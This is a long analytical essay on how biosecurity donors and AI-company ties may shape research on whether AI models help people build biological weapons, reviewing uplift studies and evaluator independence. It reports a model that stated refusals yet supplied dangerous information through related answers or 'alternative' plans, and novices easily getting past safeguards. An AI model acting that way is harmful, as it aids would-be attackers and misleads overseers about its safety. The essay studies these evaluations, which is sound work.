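NTI has also received money from both kinds of donor. It once announced $6 million over three years from Open Philanthropy and $250,000 from Gates, according to a copy of the announcement in Longterm Wiki. The Gates money was for the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of countries' preparedness for outbreaks, which NTI was developing with the Johns Hopkins centre and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Two organizations that relied on Open Philanthropy were thus building a fairly conventional public health tool. But Gates, though much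 richer, gave only about a twenty-fifth as much as Open Philanthropy, so it probably had much less influence on whom NTI hired.

A survey of leading researchers would be better evidence than any of this. Someone on the forum proposed one in reply to Lentzos, arguing that these researchers would know more about their field's needs than a few foundation staff.

### Whether attention has moved

Donors can shift attention without making a grant. Lentzos criticised Gates for two speeches that she thought had drawn journalists' and policymakers' attention towards terrorists and away from states. Officials have little time for biology in most years, so a vivid warning about one danger can easily distract them from another.

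Her worry now extends to technical safeguards. In a social media post, Lentzos (2025) agreed with the bioengineer Drew Endy that improving the software used to screen DNA orders was fine but "consumes too much attention" compared with a much bigger biosecurity risk. Some people in global health similarly object to "securitizing" their field, or treating disease mainly as a matter of national security. They tend to see effective altruists as allies of the security side because the movement is interested in deliberate attacks.

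This kind of crowding out is the hardest to prove. The evidence is mostly impressions from people who would like more attention for their own subject, including Lentzos, who has spent years on the weapons convention. Interest in attacks can also help ordinary public health, as in Batalis's argument about measles. If a defence ministry worries about bioweapons, health advocates can offer it an extra reason to pay for vaccination.

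The Gates Foundation has itself faced a version of this criticism. Some health experts say its focus on vaccines and particular diseases has crowded out primary care. Any donor that is large compared with its field will probably attract such complaints, whatever it funds.

### Where the two camps agree and part

Health donors and catastrophic-risk donors both want to find outbreaks early but don't always want the same system. A wastewater programme that looks for an engineered virus in a rich city is quite different from one that looks for animal diseases in a country with few sewers. Health donors also provide most of the money for detection. The 2024 estimate put foundations' spending on disease surveillance at about $200 million a year, crudely assuming that each donor divides its money equally among its interests. Coefficient Giving has since made detection a lower priority, so the two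 groups of donors are hardly competing over detection.

Clean indoor air and good masks protect people from flu and tuberculosis as well as from an engineered virus, so neither camp has much reason to oppose them. The two camps disagree over cost. One biosecurity researcher calculated that buying powered respirators, which use a fan to push air through a filter, at $500 each for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion. The simpler masks that Snyder-Beattie favours sell for less than $50, so the same number would cost under $4 billion, which is still a lot for a health ministry that can't fill its nursing posts.

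There is also common ground on dangerous research. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Urgent Need for an Overhaul of Global Biorisk Management*, Lentzos and her co-authors called for an international institution to track maximum-security laboratories and oversee extremely high-risk experiments. Many catastrophic-risk donors would welcome such an institution.

The camps disagree more sharply about secrecy. Epidemic control depends on scientists and governments quickly sharing what they know. Catastrophic-risk donors worry about information hazards, facts that could help an attacker, and Open Philanthropy's staff were known for being especially careful about them. A researcher on one of its biosecurity scholarships complained publicly that newcomers ended up deferring to senior people and focusing on a short list of approved ideas, such as masks and ultraviolet light. Advocates also couldn't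 fully explain to outsiders why they wanted a particular policy.

A philosopher who doubts that the risk is large had a similar experience. He asked senior effective altruists to describe the threat, and they refused because the details were too dangerous. They also rejected his suggestion that they get an independent opinion from a government health agency or the CIA. Some caution is surely right, since a published recipe can't be withdrawn. But if a donor asks outsiders to give up part of a health budget without letting them see the main evidence, they have good reason to say no. A grantmaker at another catastrophic-risk donor admitted that much of his organization's silence had more ordinary causes, such as lack of time and concern for its relations with other donors.

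Work on mirror bacteria and AI safeguards is harder still to justify as health spending. Most specialists think nobody will be able to build a mirror bacterium for at least ten years, while measles is killing children now. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping a would-be attacker doesn't protect anyone from a virus that spreads from bats. People who care mainly about deliberate attacks can still find both kinds of work worth funding, and neither costs much by the standards of global health. They probably hurt other health work mainly by taking up the time of immunologists, virologists and officials.

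### The Bio Funders Compact

There is no international body of the kind Lentzos and her co-authors proposed, so NTI and CEPI have tried to get funders to check risky research themselves. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) is a public pledge for organizations that fund work in the life sciences. Signatories promise to review the safety and security of proposals before funding them, and to check afterwards that researchers follow good practice. They must also write a plan for doing this, put a named person or team in charge, and share what they learn with other funders.

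NTI suggests that a funder look most closely at proposals that could produce a highly transmissible and virulent agent, including computer-based work that might later move into a laboratory. The funder would ask whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether it should decline the project. The grant agreement could require the laboratory to report accidents and near misses, and let the funder stop paying after a serious violation. Funders might also tell each other which research they had refused, so that a scientist couldn't simply take a dangerous proposal to another foundation.

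These are all examples, and each funder can decide how to keep the pledge. This makes it easier for very different donors to sign, but hard to say that any of them has broken the pledge. The Compact has no inspectors or penalties of its own. It becomes binding only when a funder writes its terms into a contract with a researcher.

CEPI, from the health side, and Sentinel Bio, from the catastrophic-risk side, have both signed a compact to integrate biosecurity into life science research funding. The third signatory is the Global Health Security Fund. In CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding*, its chief executive, Richard Hatchett, said he was proud that CEPI was among the first to join. The three were the founding signatories when NTI and CEPI held a first meeting of funders in October 2024, and NTI's *International Bio Funders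 Compact* still listed no others in August 2026. Gates, Wellcome and Coefficient Giving, the largest donors on either side, had not signed.

Funders may be learning from the project without signing. NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* reported a second meeting in May 2025, and NTI published a guide to assessing proposals that year. Any funder can use the guide, and a large one may prefer to keep its own review process without making a public promise about it.

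Even with many more signatories, the Compact would do little about crowding out. It deals with whether a piece of research is safe, and leaves each donor free to divide its money between natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks. Most of the grants that worried Lentzos went to policy institutes, which don't handle pathogens, so the Compact would barely affect those grants.

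## Whether donors shaped what researchers study

Lentzos warned that one donor's money could change how a whole field thinks. Research on whether AI models help people do dangerous biology is a good place to look for this effect. The main studies are few and recent, and several of their authors work for organizations that Open Philanthropy has funded. The results are mostly numbers, so readers can see whether they lean towards alarm.

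### How a donor could steer research

The simplest way for donors to shape research is to choose which topics to fund. Papers on a topic should then increase when the grants begin and decrease when they stop, while researchers with other funding show less interest in it. This is hard to check for AI and biology because the grants grew over the same years that OpenAI released ChatGPT (late 2022) and governments started asking for safety tests (2023). SecureBio told NIST, the American standards agency, that it had expanded its technical team to study AI because the technology was progressing so quickly. That is believable, but funding from Open Philanthropy also made the expansion easier to afford.

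A donor can also choose people, through fellowships and repeated grants to the same organizations. If so, the same people should keep appearing as authors, advisers and judges, and they do. Jasper Götting of SecureBio led the work on a 2025 virology test, co-wrote a 2026 study of novices and sat on a committee for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Ella Guest of RAND co-wrote RAND's main experiment on the subject and also helped with that trial. The field is so small that such overlaps would probably exist whoever paid for it. They matter most if these people tend to reach the same conclusions.

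Donors' influence on methods is harder to see. A donor might fund experiments that can produce only worrying or inconclusive results, or leave unfunded the comparisons that could show a danger is small.

Whether donors discourage dissent is even harder to observe. Researchers who hope for another grant may keep their doubts to themselves or leave a disappointing result unpublished. If so, published null results (experiments that find no significant difference) should be rare, and criticism should come mostly from outsiders or in private. Some critics have spoken to reporters only anonymously, but they may have had other reasons.

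### An MIT class and a RAND experiment

The most criticized study was a class exercise. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described how three groups of three or four non-scientists at MIT spent an hour asking chatbots how an untrained person might cause a pandemic. The researchers conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert reliably, but concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identified pandemic-capable pathogens, language models would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

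No group tried the same task without a chatbot, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots added. The researchers called it "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", but published because they found the results worrying enough to justify a warning.

The paper names no funder. Two of its five authors, including Kevin Esvelt, were affiliated with SecureBio, and Open Philanthropy had been funding Esvelt's work since 2019. The authors' affiliations were another possible source of bias. The paper recommends that outside experts test new models before release and that companies screen all synthetic DNA. SecureBio tests models, and Esvelt was also affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, which screens synthetic DNA.

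RAND's experiment included the missing comparison with internet-only teams. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 45 researchers played attackers in teams of three. The researchers came from RAND (27) and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific (18). In each of four imaginary scenarios, one team had only the internet and two had the internet and a language model. Three extra teams with different skills brought the total to 15. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with a limit of 80 hours per person.

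Four experts scored the plans' biological feasibility (b) from 1 to 9, and four others scored their operational feasibility (o) on the same scale. The researchers measured each plan's viability as the geometric mean of the two scores, √(b × o). A plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The geometric mean suits this purpose because an attack has to be feasible in both respects to succeed.

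In the main comparison of 12 teams, those with a language model scored an average of 3.30 and those without one scored 3.52. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and no plan was good enough to work. The researchers concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023.

Twelve teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models could have raised scores by up to 0.8 points or lowered them by up to 1.2. The mix of skills in a team seemed to matter more than access to a model. One of the two models also refused many questions. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither this study nor another recent experiment was conclusive. Sceptics had made a similar objection to the MIT exercise.

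### Who paid for RAND's null result

The report credits its funding to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" but names no donor. Open Philanthropy is a likely candidate. Its first gift to RAND, in April 2023, went partly to a fund for research on emerging technology, and the experiment used models from summer 2023. The director of RAND's technology and security policy centre, which Open Philanthropy has also funded, oversaw the wider set of projects that included the study.

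The researchers also thank RAND's president, Jason Matheny, for emphasizing the importance of research on AI and biological risks. Open Philanthropy trusted Matheny enough to let him decide how to spend several large gifts. If Open Philanthropy did fund the study, it probably influenced the topic by choosing Matheny, but the researchers still published a result that weakened the case for alarm. RAND had already published the study's design in 2023, so dropping the project quietly would have been awkward.

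### Testing models against virologists

SecureBio's 2025 Virology Capabilities Test consists of hard questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory. The leading model at the time outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

The experts averaged about 22%. They had to pick out every correct statement from a list, so one mistake made the whole answer wrong. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. The result shows that a model can answer such questions better than a virologist working alone, but it doesn't show what anyone could do with the answers.

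It is unclear who paid for the test. Open Philanthropy had given SecureBio $4 million in general support shortly before, so it may well have covered part of the cost. In March 2025 it also gave SecureBio $37,000 to measure how well experts do as a group. Virologists can normally ask colleagues for help, so a group might narrow the model's lead. A donor that wanted only frightening results would have had little reason to fund stronger human competition. But Open Philanthropy also gave $18,550 for an online dashboard that tracks models' scores on biology tests, which would help publicize their progress.

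### Two trials, two answers

Two larger studies came out in February 2026 and pointed in different directions.

*LLM Novice Uplift* compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. They had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was about three and a half times that of the novices with only the internet.

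Novices using AI models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the models often did better on their own. Nearly 90% of the novices reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

The one exception was a virology design task for which the researchers gave every participant the key published paper. Participants without models scored 58% and those with models scored 53%, a difference too small to mean much. Much of the help models give on such tasks may therefore come from finding the right source. The researchers are mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, and they acknowledge no outside funder.

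Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a laboratory instead of on computers, and only about 6% of novices completed the core tasks, with or without a model. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and outside forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals were less likely to explain the result than in RAND's experiment.

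The models may still have helped a little. In the group with models, 69% of participants succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

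The Packard Foundation, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum helped pay for this trial. Funding from both AI companies and a donor that worries about catastrophes was a reasonable safeguard, because the companies might prefer a reassuring answer and the donor might expect an alarming one.

### Results follow the method more than the funder

| Study | Known funding | Comparison | Main result |
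|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | None named; SecureBio and MIT authors | None | Authors judged the risk serious |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Unnamed RAND donors and RAND's own income | Teams with and without models | No significant difference |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | Unclear; SecureBio had Open Philanthropy support | Models and expert virologists | Best model beat 94% of experts |
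| *LLM Novice Uplift*, 2026 | None named; SecureBio and Scale AI authors | Novices with and without models | Accuracy rose from 5% to over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard | Novices with and without models | No significant difference |

Two of these five studies found no significant difference on their main measure. Such results should be rare if donors had pushed researchers toward alarming findings. Open Philanthropy probably funded one of the two, and a donor with a similar outlook helped fund the other. OpenAI's own 2024 experiment, with 50 experts and 50 students, also found no significant benefit, though the company has obvious reasons to welcome that result.

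These five studies are poor evidence for the crude charge that donors pay for conclusions. But they are prominent studies rather than a random sample, and nobody can count results that researchers never published.

The disagreement among the studies has more to do with method. Models look impressive when they answer questions or help someone at a computer, but much less so when they help novices work with real cells. A donor could therefore tilt the evidence without interfering in any study, by paying for more of one kind. Written tests are far cheaper than eight weeks in a laboratory with 153 people, so even a donor with no preference might end up funding more of the studies that produce alarming results. The Hewlett Foundation has addressed this problem with a grant to study how well test scores predict laboratory ability.

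The 2026 call for proposals shows the main donor's preferences more clearly. In it, Coefficient Giving suggested "rule-in" evaluations of whether models can help experts work with dangerous new pathogens. A positive result on a rule-in test would be strong evidence of danger, but a negative result may mean only that the test was too hard or the participants were unskilled. If most studies are of this kind, the published record will contain alarming and inconclusive findings but hardly any reassuring ones.

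There is a good argument for such tests, because governments and companies are unlikely to act on ambiguous evidence. But the call came soon after a trial in which novices gained little, and it was for similar work on experts, who were more likely to gain. Defenders can see this as learning from the evidence, while critics can see a donor that will keep changing the question until it gets a worrying answer. The two sides could settle this by agreeing beforehand on what result with experts would justify spending less.

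None of these studies can show what current models do. RAND used models from 2023, and the two 2026 trials mostly used models from the first half of 2025. Anthropic has since reported that trained biologists scored 0.64 on planning tasks with newer models and 0.37 with the internet alone, a significant difference, although the judges considered none of the plans fully workable. The older null results are therefore weak evidence that today's risk is low, but they do show that researchers with such funding were willing to publish null results.

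### "Propaganda or Science"

The best-known attack on this research, *Propaganda or Science*, came in late 2023, before any of the larger trials. In it, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly.

1a3orn thought the argument needed evidence that a model provides information people can't easily find on the internet or in a textbook, and that the lack of this information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies elsewhere, such as in obtaining materials or growing a pathogen, a model can remove only the other 0.1%.

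None of the citations met this standard. The best were statements from Anthropic, but nobody outside the company could see the data behind them. Most of the rest depended on the MIT exercise. 1a3orn added that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the bad papers, and accused it of supporting research that would give the same answer whatever the truth was.

The criticism of the evidence has held up well. In the replies to *Propaganda or Science*, a SecureBio employee agreed that none of the papers showed that existing models increased the risk. One of the policy paper's authors thought the objections to the quality of the biological evidence were valid. A second SecureBio paper dealt with open models. One of its authors conceded that, without a comparison group that used only the internet, it could not show that current models helped non-experts, but stood by its warning about future models.

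1a3orn was less fair to the policy paper. The paper said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky, and it asked developers to assess future ones. 1a3orn later accepted that the essay should have paid more attention to this distinction between existing and future models. The essay had also treated the paper as representative partly because AI policy specialists had praised it, but those specialists were the paper's co-authors.

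The claim about money is the weakest part. A researcher who had worked for another grantee for a year and a half had never heard of Open Philanthropy asking the organization to work on anything specific, except for one set of case studies that Karnofsky wanted. This testimony is useful, but researchers can usually guess what a funder likes without being told. It also counts in the donor's favour that it had funded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. That institute employed the researcher whose paper, cited approvingly by 1a3orn, argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a bioweapon.

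1a3orn checked who had funded the papers that seemed bad, but not who had funded the good ones. The essay therefore lacked a comparison group, which was also 1a3orn's main complaint about the MIT exercise.

1a3orn had predicted that later studies would always give the same answer, but they did not. They also included the comparisons that 1a3orn had asked for in the essay. It is hard to say how much the essay influenced this, since RAND had already designed its experiment.

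### Claims that outsiders cannot check

The SecureBio employee, who disclosed being funded by Open Philanthropy, offered another explanation for the thin evidence, saying that people in the field often base their views partly on information they consider too dangerous to publish. The employee admitted that this is risky, because people can misunderstand the information they keep secret and be wrong.

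1a3orn replied that an organization seeking new laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding. 1a3orn added that it should say publicly what would change its mind, and pay trusted people who disagree with it to work on joint studies.

Secrecy gives a main donor more influence than its money alone would. When the main arguments are private, newcomers can't read them and decide which are weak. They have to learn them from senior people, many of whom the donor employs or funds. The researcher on an Open Philanthropy scholarship who criticized this culture thought the donor's staff effectively controlled who could build the effective altruist part of the field. These staff were also too busy to explain their thinking in person, so others could neither learn nor challenge it.

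That researcher proposed clearer written guidance, a trusted person whom newcomers could ask, and a closed forum where people could argue about sensitive questions. The forum would help correct honest mistakes, but it would do less to correct a shared bias if the donor's staff and grantees decided who could join.

The experiments show that much of this research doesn't need secrecy. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials in place of dangerous ones and published their analysis code and results. RAND released the scores given to its imaginary attack plans, but not the plans themselves. But outsiders still can't see why researchers think certain tasks are the ones that would hold an attacker back. They can check that novices did badly at cloning DNA, for example, but not whether an attacker would need to do it. Experts with security clearances could review that judgement, provided they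 didn't also depend on the donor.

### Paying to find out how likely attacks are

Open Philanthropy funded some work that could have undermined its own priorities. It recommended $1,391,169 for projects that estimate the likelihood of biological threats, especially from base rates (how often such events have happened in the past). The recipients, who applied through an open call, included Gryphon Scientific, several independent researchers and a group at Arizona State University led by Kathleen Vogel.

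The donor has been accused of paying for alarm, but it chose Vogel, who has long argued that making biological weapons depends on hands-on skills that written instructions don't convey well. Her argument is a reason to doubt that a chatbot would help much. She later joined the advisory board of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

Researchers are also unlikely to find frightening numbers in the historical record. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, of which 36, or roughly one in 5,800, involved a biological weapon. Those 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each. A donor could reasonably argue that AI may make the past a poor guide, but the donor still paid people to study it.

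The sum was small, about 0.5% of the $260 million or more in biosecurity grants that Coefficient Giving had listed by June 2026. The funding shows that the donor was willing to support people who might disagree with it, but not that a low estimate would have changed how the donor spent the rest.

### What would settle the question

A good first test of donors' influence would be to collect every study of AI and biological risk, record who funded each one, and have people who can't see the funders classify the findings. Nobody appears to have published such a review. If studies funded by catastrophic-risk donors found danger more often than other studies with similar methods and models, the critics would have a much stronger case.

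Finding out whether donors shaped what researchers study would require tracing each organization's general support as well as the funding acknowledged in its papers, and looking for registered trials that never produced a paper. Of the five studies in the table, only the trial by Hong and colleagues clearly names its outside funders. A count based on acknowledgements alone would list the two papers with SecureBio authors as having no funder, although Open Philanthropy has supported SecureBio for years.

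Another problem is that only about a dozen trials have compared how people do on biology tasks with and without AI models. Suppose there were 11, and that five of the six with money from these donors showed a benefit from AI, compared with two of the other five. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so even a careful count might not convince either side for some years.

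Coefficient Giving could run a better test of whether it influences topics, because it knows which applicants to its 2026 call it turned down. An outside researcher could compare what applicants who narrowly won funding and those who narrowly missed it publish over the next few years. If the unsuccessful applicants found other money and studied much the same things, the donor's choice of topics would matter less than critics fear. If they moved to different subjects, that would be good evidence that the grants determine what the field studies, though not that they determine its findings.

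## Whether ties to AI companies weaken independent risk assessment

Much of the money for independent work on AI and biology comes from people or institutions with some connection to an AI company. What people stand to gain from these connections varies a lot, and several of the best-known ones have ended.

### Ties through Open Philanthropy

Dustin Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, the year former OpenAI staff founded it, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). He promised to put any returns back into his philanthropy. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic went public, the New York Times expected his stake to be worth billions of dollars, according to an excerpt in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Moskovitz had also been a non-voting observer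 on Anthropic's board. He has since distanced himself somewhat from the company, and worries publicly that AI is advancing too fast for society to control.

If Moskovitz keeps the promise, any gains from Anthropic will go to his philanthropy. A higher share price would provide more money for grants, so Coefficient Giving's staff and grantees have some reason to want the company to prosper. The same link makes funding for outside scrutiny less reliable. If AI shares fell, that funding would shrink just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient Giving achieves a cleaner separation by passing equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, but this applies to the grantmaker's own investments, not to the Anthropic stake Moskovitz bought years earlier.

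The tie to OpenAI is older and weaker. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was "a little-known nonprofit research lab", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The grant funded work on AI safety and gave Open Philanthropy no shares. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. But Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more commercial, and he now has a financial reason to want OpenAI's main rival to do well.

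Open Philanthropy's personal links to Anthropic were closer. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors in 2023, though he had no financial interest in the company. He left the board in 2024. Karnofsky, who used to help decide which safety groups got grants, now works at Anthropic. He led the February 2026 revision of its main safety policy, so he helps decide what the company asks of outside reviewers.

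Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest rules required grantmakers to list family members, partners, close friends and former employers who might benefit from their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. Its lawyers could then require a second reviewer or take the person off the grant. The rules also restricted trading in certain companies' shares. These rules are sensible for employees, but they can't do much when the main donor has the conflict, because nobody on the staff can take his place.

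In September 2023, while running the think tank RAND, Jason Matheny became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with the power to choose some of the company's directors. RAND reviewed the appointment for conflicts, and its spokesperson called him a "financially disinterested trustee". He left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. For about three months, he helped oversee a company that makes AI models, led RAND while it was studying whether such models help attackers, and controlled several of Open Philanthropy's gifts to it.

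RAND published its experiment soon afterwards, and the null result was convenient for AI companies. That is a poor reason to suspect the study, whose design RAND had already published, and nothing suggests that Matheny interfered. But a reader who learns of the trust seat later may well wonder whether it influenced the study, and RAND could have avoided that question if he had declined the seat.

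### Gifts from Anthropic's staff and OpenAI's biodefence shares

The next large source of money is Anthropic's own staff. The seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their wealth, worth about $37.8 billion in total at the company's early 2026 valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, an example of how hard it is to find even journalists outside this network. Anthropic also pays for some of the giving. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that the figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors include a non-cash expense for charitable giving.

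Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside review by bodies with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews. A nonprofit that depends on those employees for its budget can arguably still meet the recommendation, since a gift is not a share in the company.

Some of this money may pass through Coefficient Giving. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Berger, told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, alleges that Coefficient Giving refused to fund her group because the grantmaker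 serves Anthropic's interests. Outsiders can't easily test her claim, because a grantmaker can turn down a campaign group for many ordinary reasons. The claim would be easier to judge if Coefficient Giving published its rejections.

OpenAI has bought shares in companies that defend against biological attacks. In November 2025 it led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, which looks for new biological risks from AI and develops defences against them. A month earlier it had backed Valthos, a biosecurity software company. OpenAI directors Sam Altman and Nicole Seligman also received shares in Red Queen Bio because they had invested in Helix Nano, the company it grew out of. OpenAI's compliance chief and the directors without a conflict approved the deal. Altman and Seligman took no part in the approval, according to Seetharaman in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*.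 Neither start-up appears to have announced any change in OpenAI's holding since.

Helix Nano had also helped OpenAI create tests of biological risk. It could be a problem if the same people keep designing tests, because OpenAI now owns part of their new company. Otherwise, these investments matter less for risk assessment than funding for evaluators.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

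The OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio's detection division a $17.2 million grant in August 2026, while SecureBio's AI division was testing OpenAI's models. The grant was more than twice SecureBio's total income in 2024. The foundation is legally separate from OpenAI, but it owns about a quarter of the company, and the two have almost the same board.

The grant came from the nonprofit foundation, but the relationship behind it began while Yo Shavit was working on national security policy at OpenAI, the company. Shavit and Jeff Kaufman, who runs the detection division, first met on a call in May 2025. When Kaufman told his team about the call, their main response was that OpenAI could start by not making models that help people cause pandemics. Over the following months, Shavit introduced Kaufman to Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. Shavit and Zaremba then both moved from the company to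 the foundation, where the talks continued.

SecureBio and the foundation agreed on several safeguards. Only the detection division may spend the money, which it keeps in a separate account. The two divisions have separate leaders, budgets and targets. The grant places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio can research, publish or say. Nobody in detection reviews the AI division's reports before they come out, and Kaufman has told the AI division's head that the division should ignore any effect on future grants. Kaufman says the foundation wanted these protections as much as he did and asked to see SecureBio's policies to check that they were strong enough.

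Kaufman's best evidence that the separation works is a report on GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two early versions of the model from April 2 to April 9, 2026. The foundation had been discussing the grant for months but had not decided. The AI division's leaders knew about the grant discussions and still published a critical report. Kaufman said the model would seem to refuse a dangerous question but then provide the information by answering a closely related one, which made its safeguards "illusory" on those tests.

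SecureBio's report includes several uncomfortable results. In one protein design task, the model stated a refusal in every run but often went on to research an "alternative" plan that met many of the original dangerous aims. The model also scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every human expert who had taken it. Three biologists who spent about 22 hours questioning two versions of the model found that a more innocent framing could weaken some refusals.

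But the opening summary is milder than Kaufman's account. It describes the model's refusals in conversation as "relatively robust" and leaves out the finding that some refusals contained answers, though it does warn that the model could help experts plan something dangerous. The difference in tone may be innocent. Kaufman was describing particular tests, while the summary covers the whole assessment, and OpenAI had switched off an extra layer of filtering that ordinary users would face. However, a writer who wanted to please OpenAI might have made the same choices.

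The report is good evidence against crude pressure, since an organization willing to trade its findings for money would have softened or delayed it. It is much weaker evidence against what Kaufman calls the real worry, "a subtle drift" towards generosity without anyone asking for it. He promised that if anyone used the grant to pressure the AI division, he would speak out and, if necessary, resign. He also asked readers to point out anything unfairly kind to OpenAI or Anthropic, or unfairly harsh because SecureBio was trying too hard to look independent.

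### What readers objected to

Some readers were unconvinced. One argued that asking the public to keep SecureBio honest did little except make Kaufman feel better, and that if he resigned, someone less scrupulous would take the job. That is a fair criticism of the promise to resign, which depends on Kaufman noticing a drift he has described as subtle. It applies less to the separate account and the rule against reviewing reports, which work no matter who is in charge.

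The same reader thought a truly independent arrangement would have provided several years of funding. This grant pays for only about a year's work, so SecureBio may soon want a renewal, quite possibly while its other division is testing OpenAI's next model. Kaufman replied that he had never asked for longer funding, and that not asking might have been a mistake.

Another question was whether the AI division had been free to object. Kaufman answered that its staff had repeatedly encouraged him to accept the money because they didn't expect it to affect their work. Their support is reassuring, but they work for an organization that was about to receive its largest known grant, and stopping it would have taken some courage.

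The broadest objection is about what SecureBio would have done without the grant. Kaufman thought that refusing money linked to OpenAI would have delayed the detection work by about six months, and that refusing everything linked to AI companies, including gifts from Anthropic's employees and probably Coefficient Giving's grants, would have made it extremely hard to raise funds. SecureBio would then have had to shrink a lot or take up work it considered less useful.

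### Companies also pay for the tests

OpenAI paid SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 evaluation. This common arrangement is a closer tie than the foundation's grant, because the money goes directly from the company to the people judging its model. SecureBio's principles for model assessment allow it to ask a company to cover its costs, though it does some projects without payment. It never accepts fees that depend on the result, and it promises to disclose the funding in its public reports.

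Groups that study AI models draw the line in different places:

| Group | Payment for evaluations | Other money connected to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Sometimes asks companies to cover costs | Detection division accepted the OpenAI Foundation's grant |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for a fair market price | No grants or investments from companies it evaluates |
| METR | Takes no money from AI companies | Refuses gifts from their executives and from people it works with on major risk decisions |

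Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) allows a company to buy an evaluation but not to donate. Read literally, the rule might permit a grant from a legally separate foundation, but the reason for the rule would still count against accepting one, since the foundation's wealth depends on the company. METR's policy, as METR described it to Transformer, is the strictest of the three, and METR has turned down donations to protect its reputation for impartiality.

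Yet even METR needs an AI company's permission to study an unreleased model, and Kaufman worries far more about this than about fees. Companies decide who gets access and under what conditions, so an evaluator has a strong reason to stay on good terms with all of them. As he understands it, companies often allow only a short test because they want to release the model quickly, or they leave its safeguards on, so nobody can measure what it knows underneath.

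Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem across the industry in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts negotiated with each company. They rarely get more than a few weeks, and often get only days. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators may hold back critical findings for fear of losing access to the next model. Several of the coauthors work for evaluation groups, so they would benefit from more auditing but also know these contracts first-hand.

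SecureBio got better terms than that for GPT-5.5 in one respect, because OpenAI turned off its filters, but SecureBio had only eight days. Companies also see SecureBio's reports before publication. They can ask it to remove confidential business information but have no right to remove a bad result. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a later OpenAI model, says that the company suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. Such help is useful because underestimating a model's abilities is dangerous, but it also means that evaluators need the cooperation of the engineers whose work they are judging.

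### A donation can provide cover

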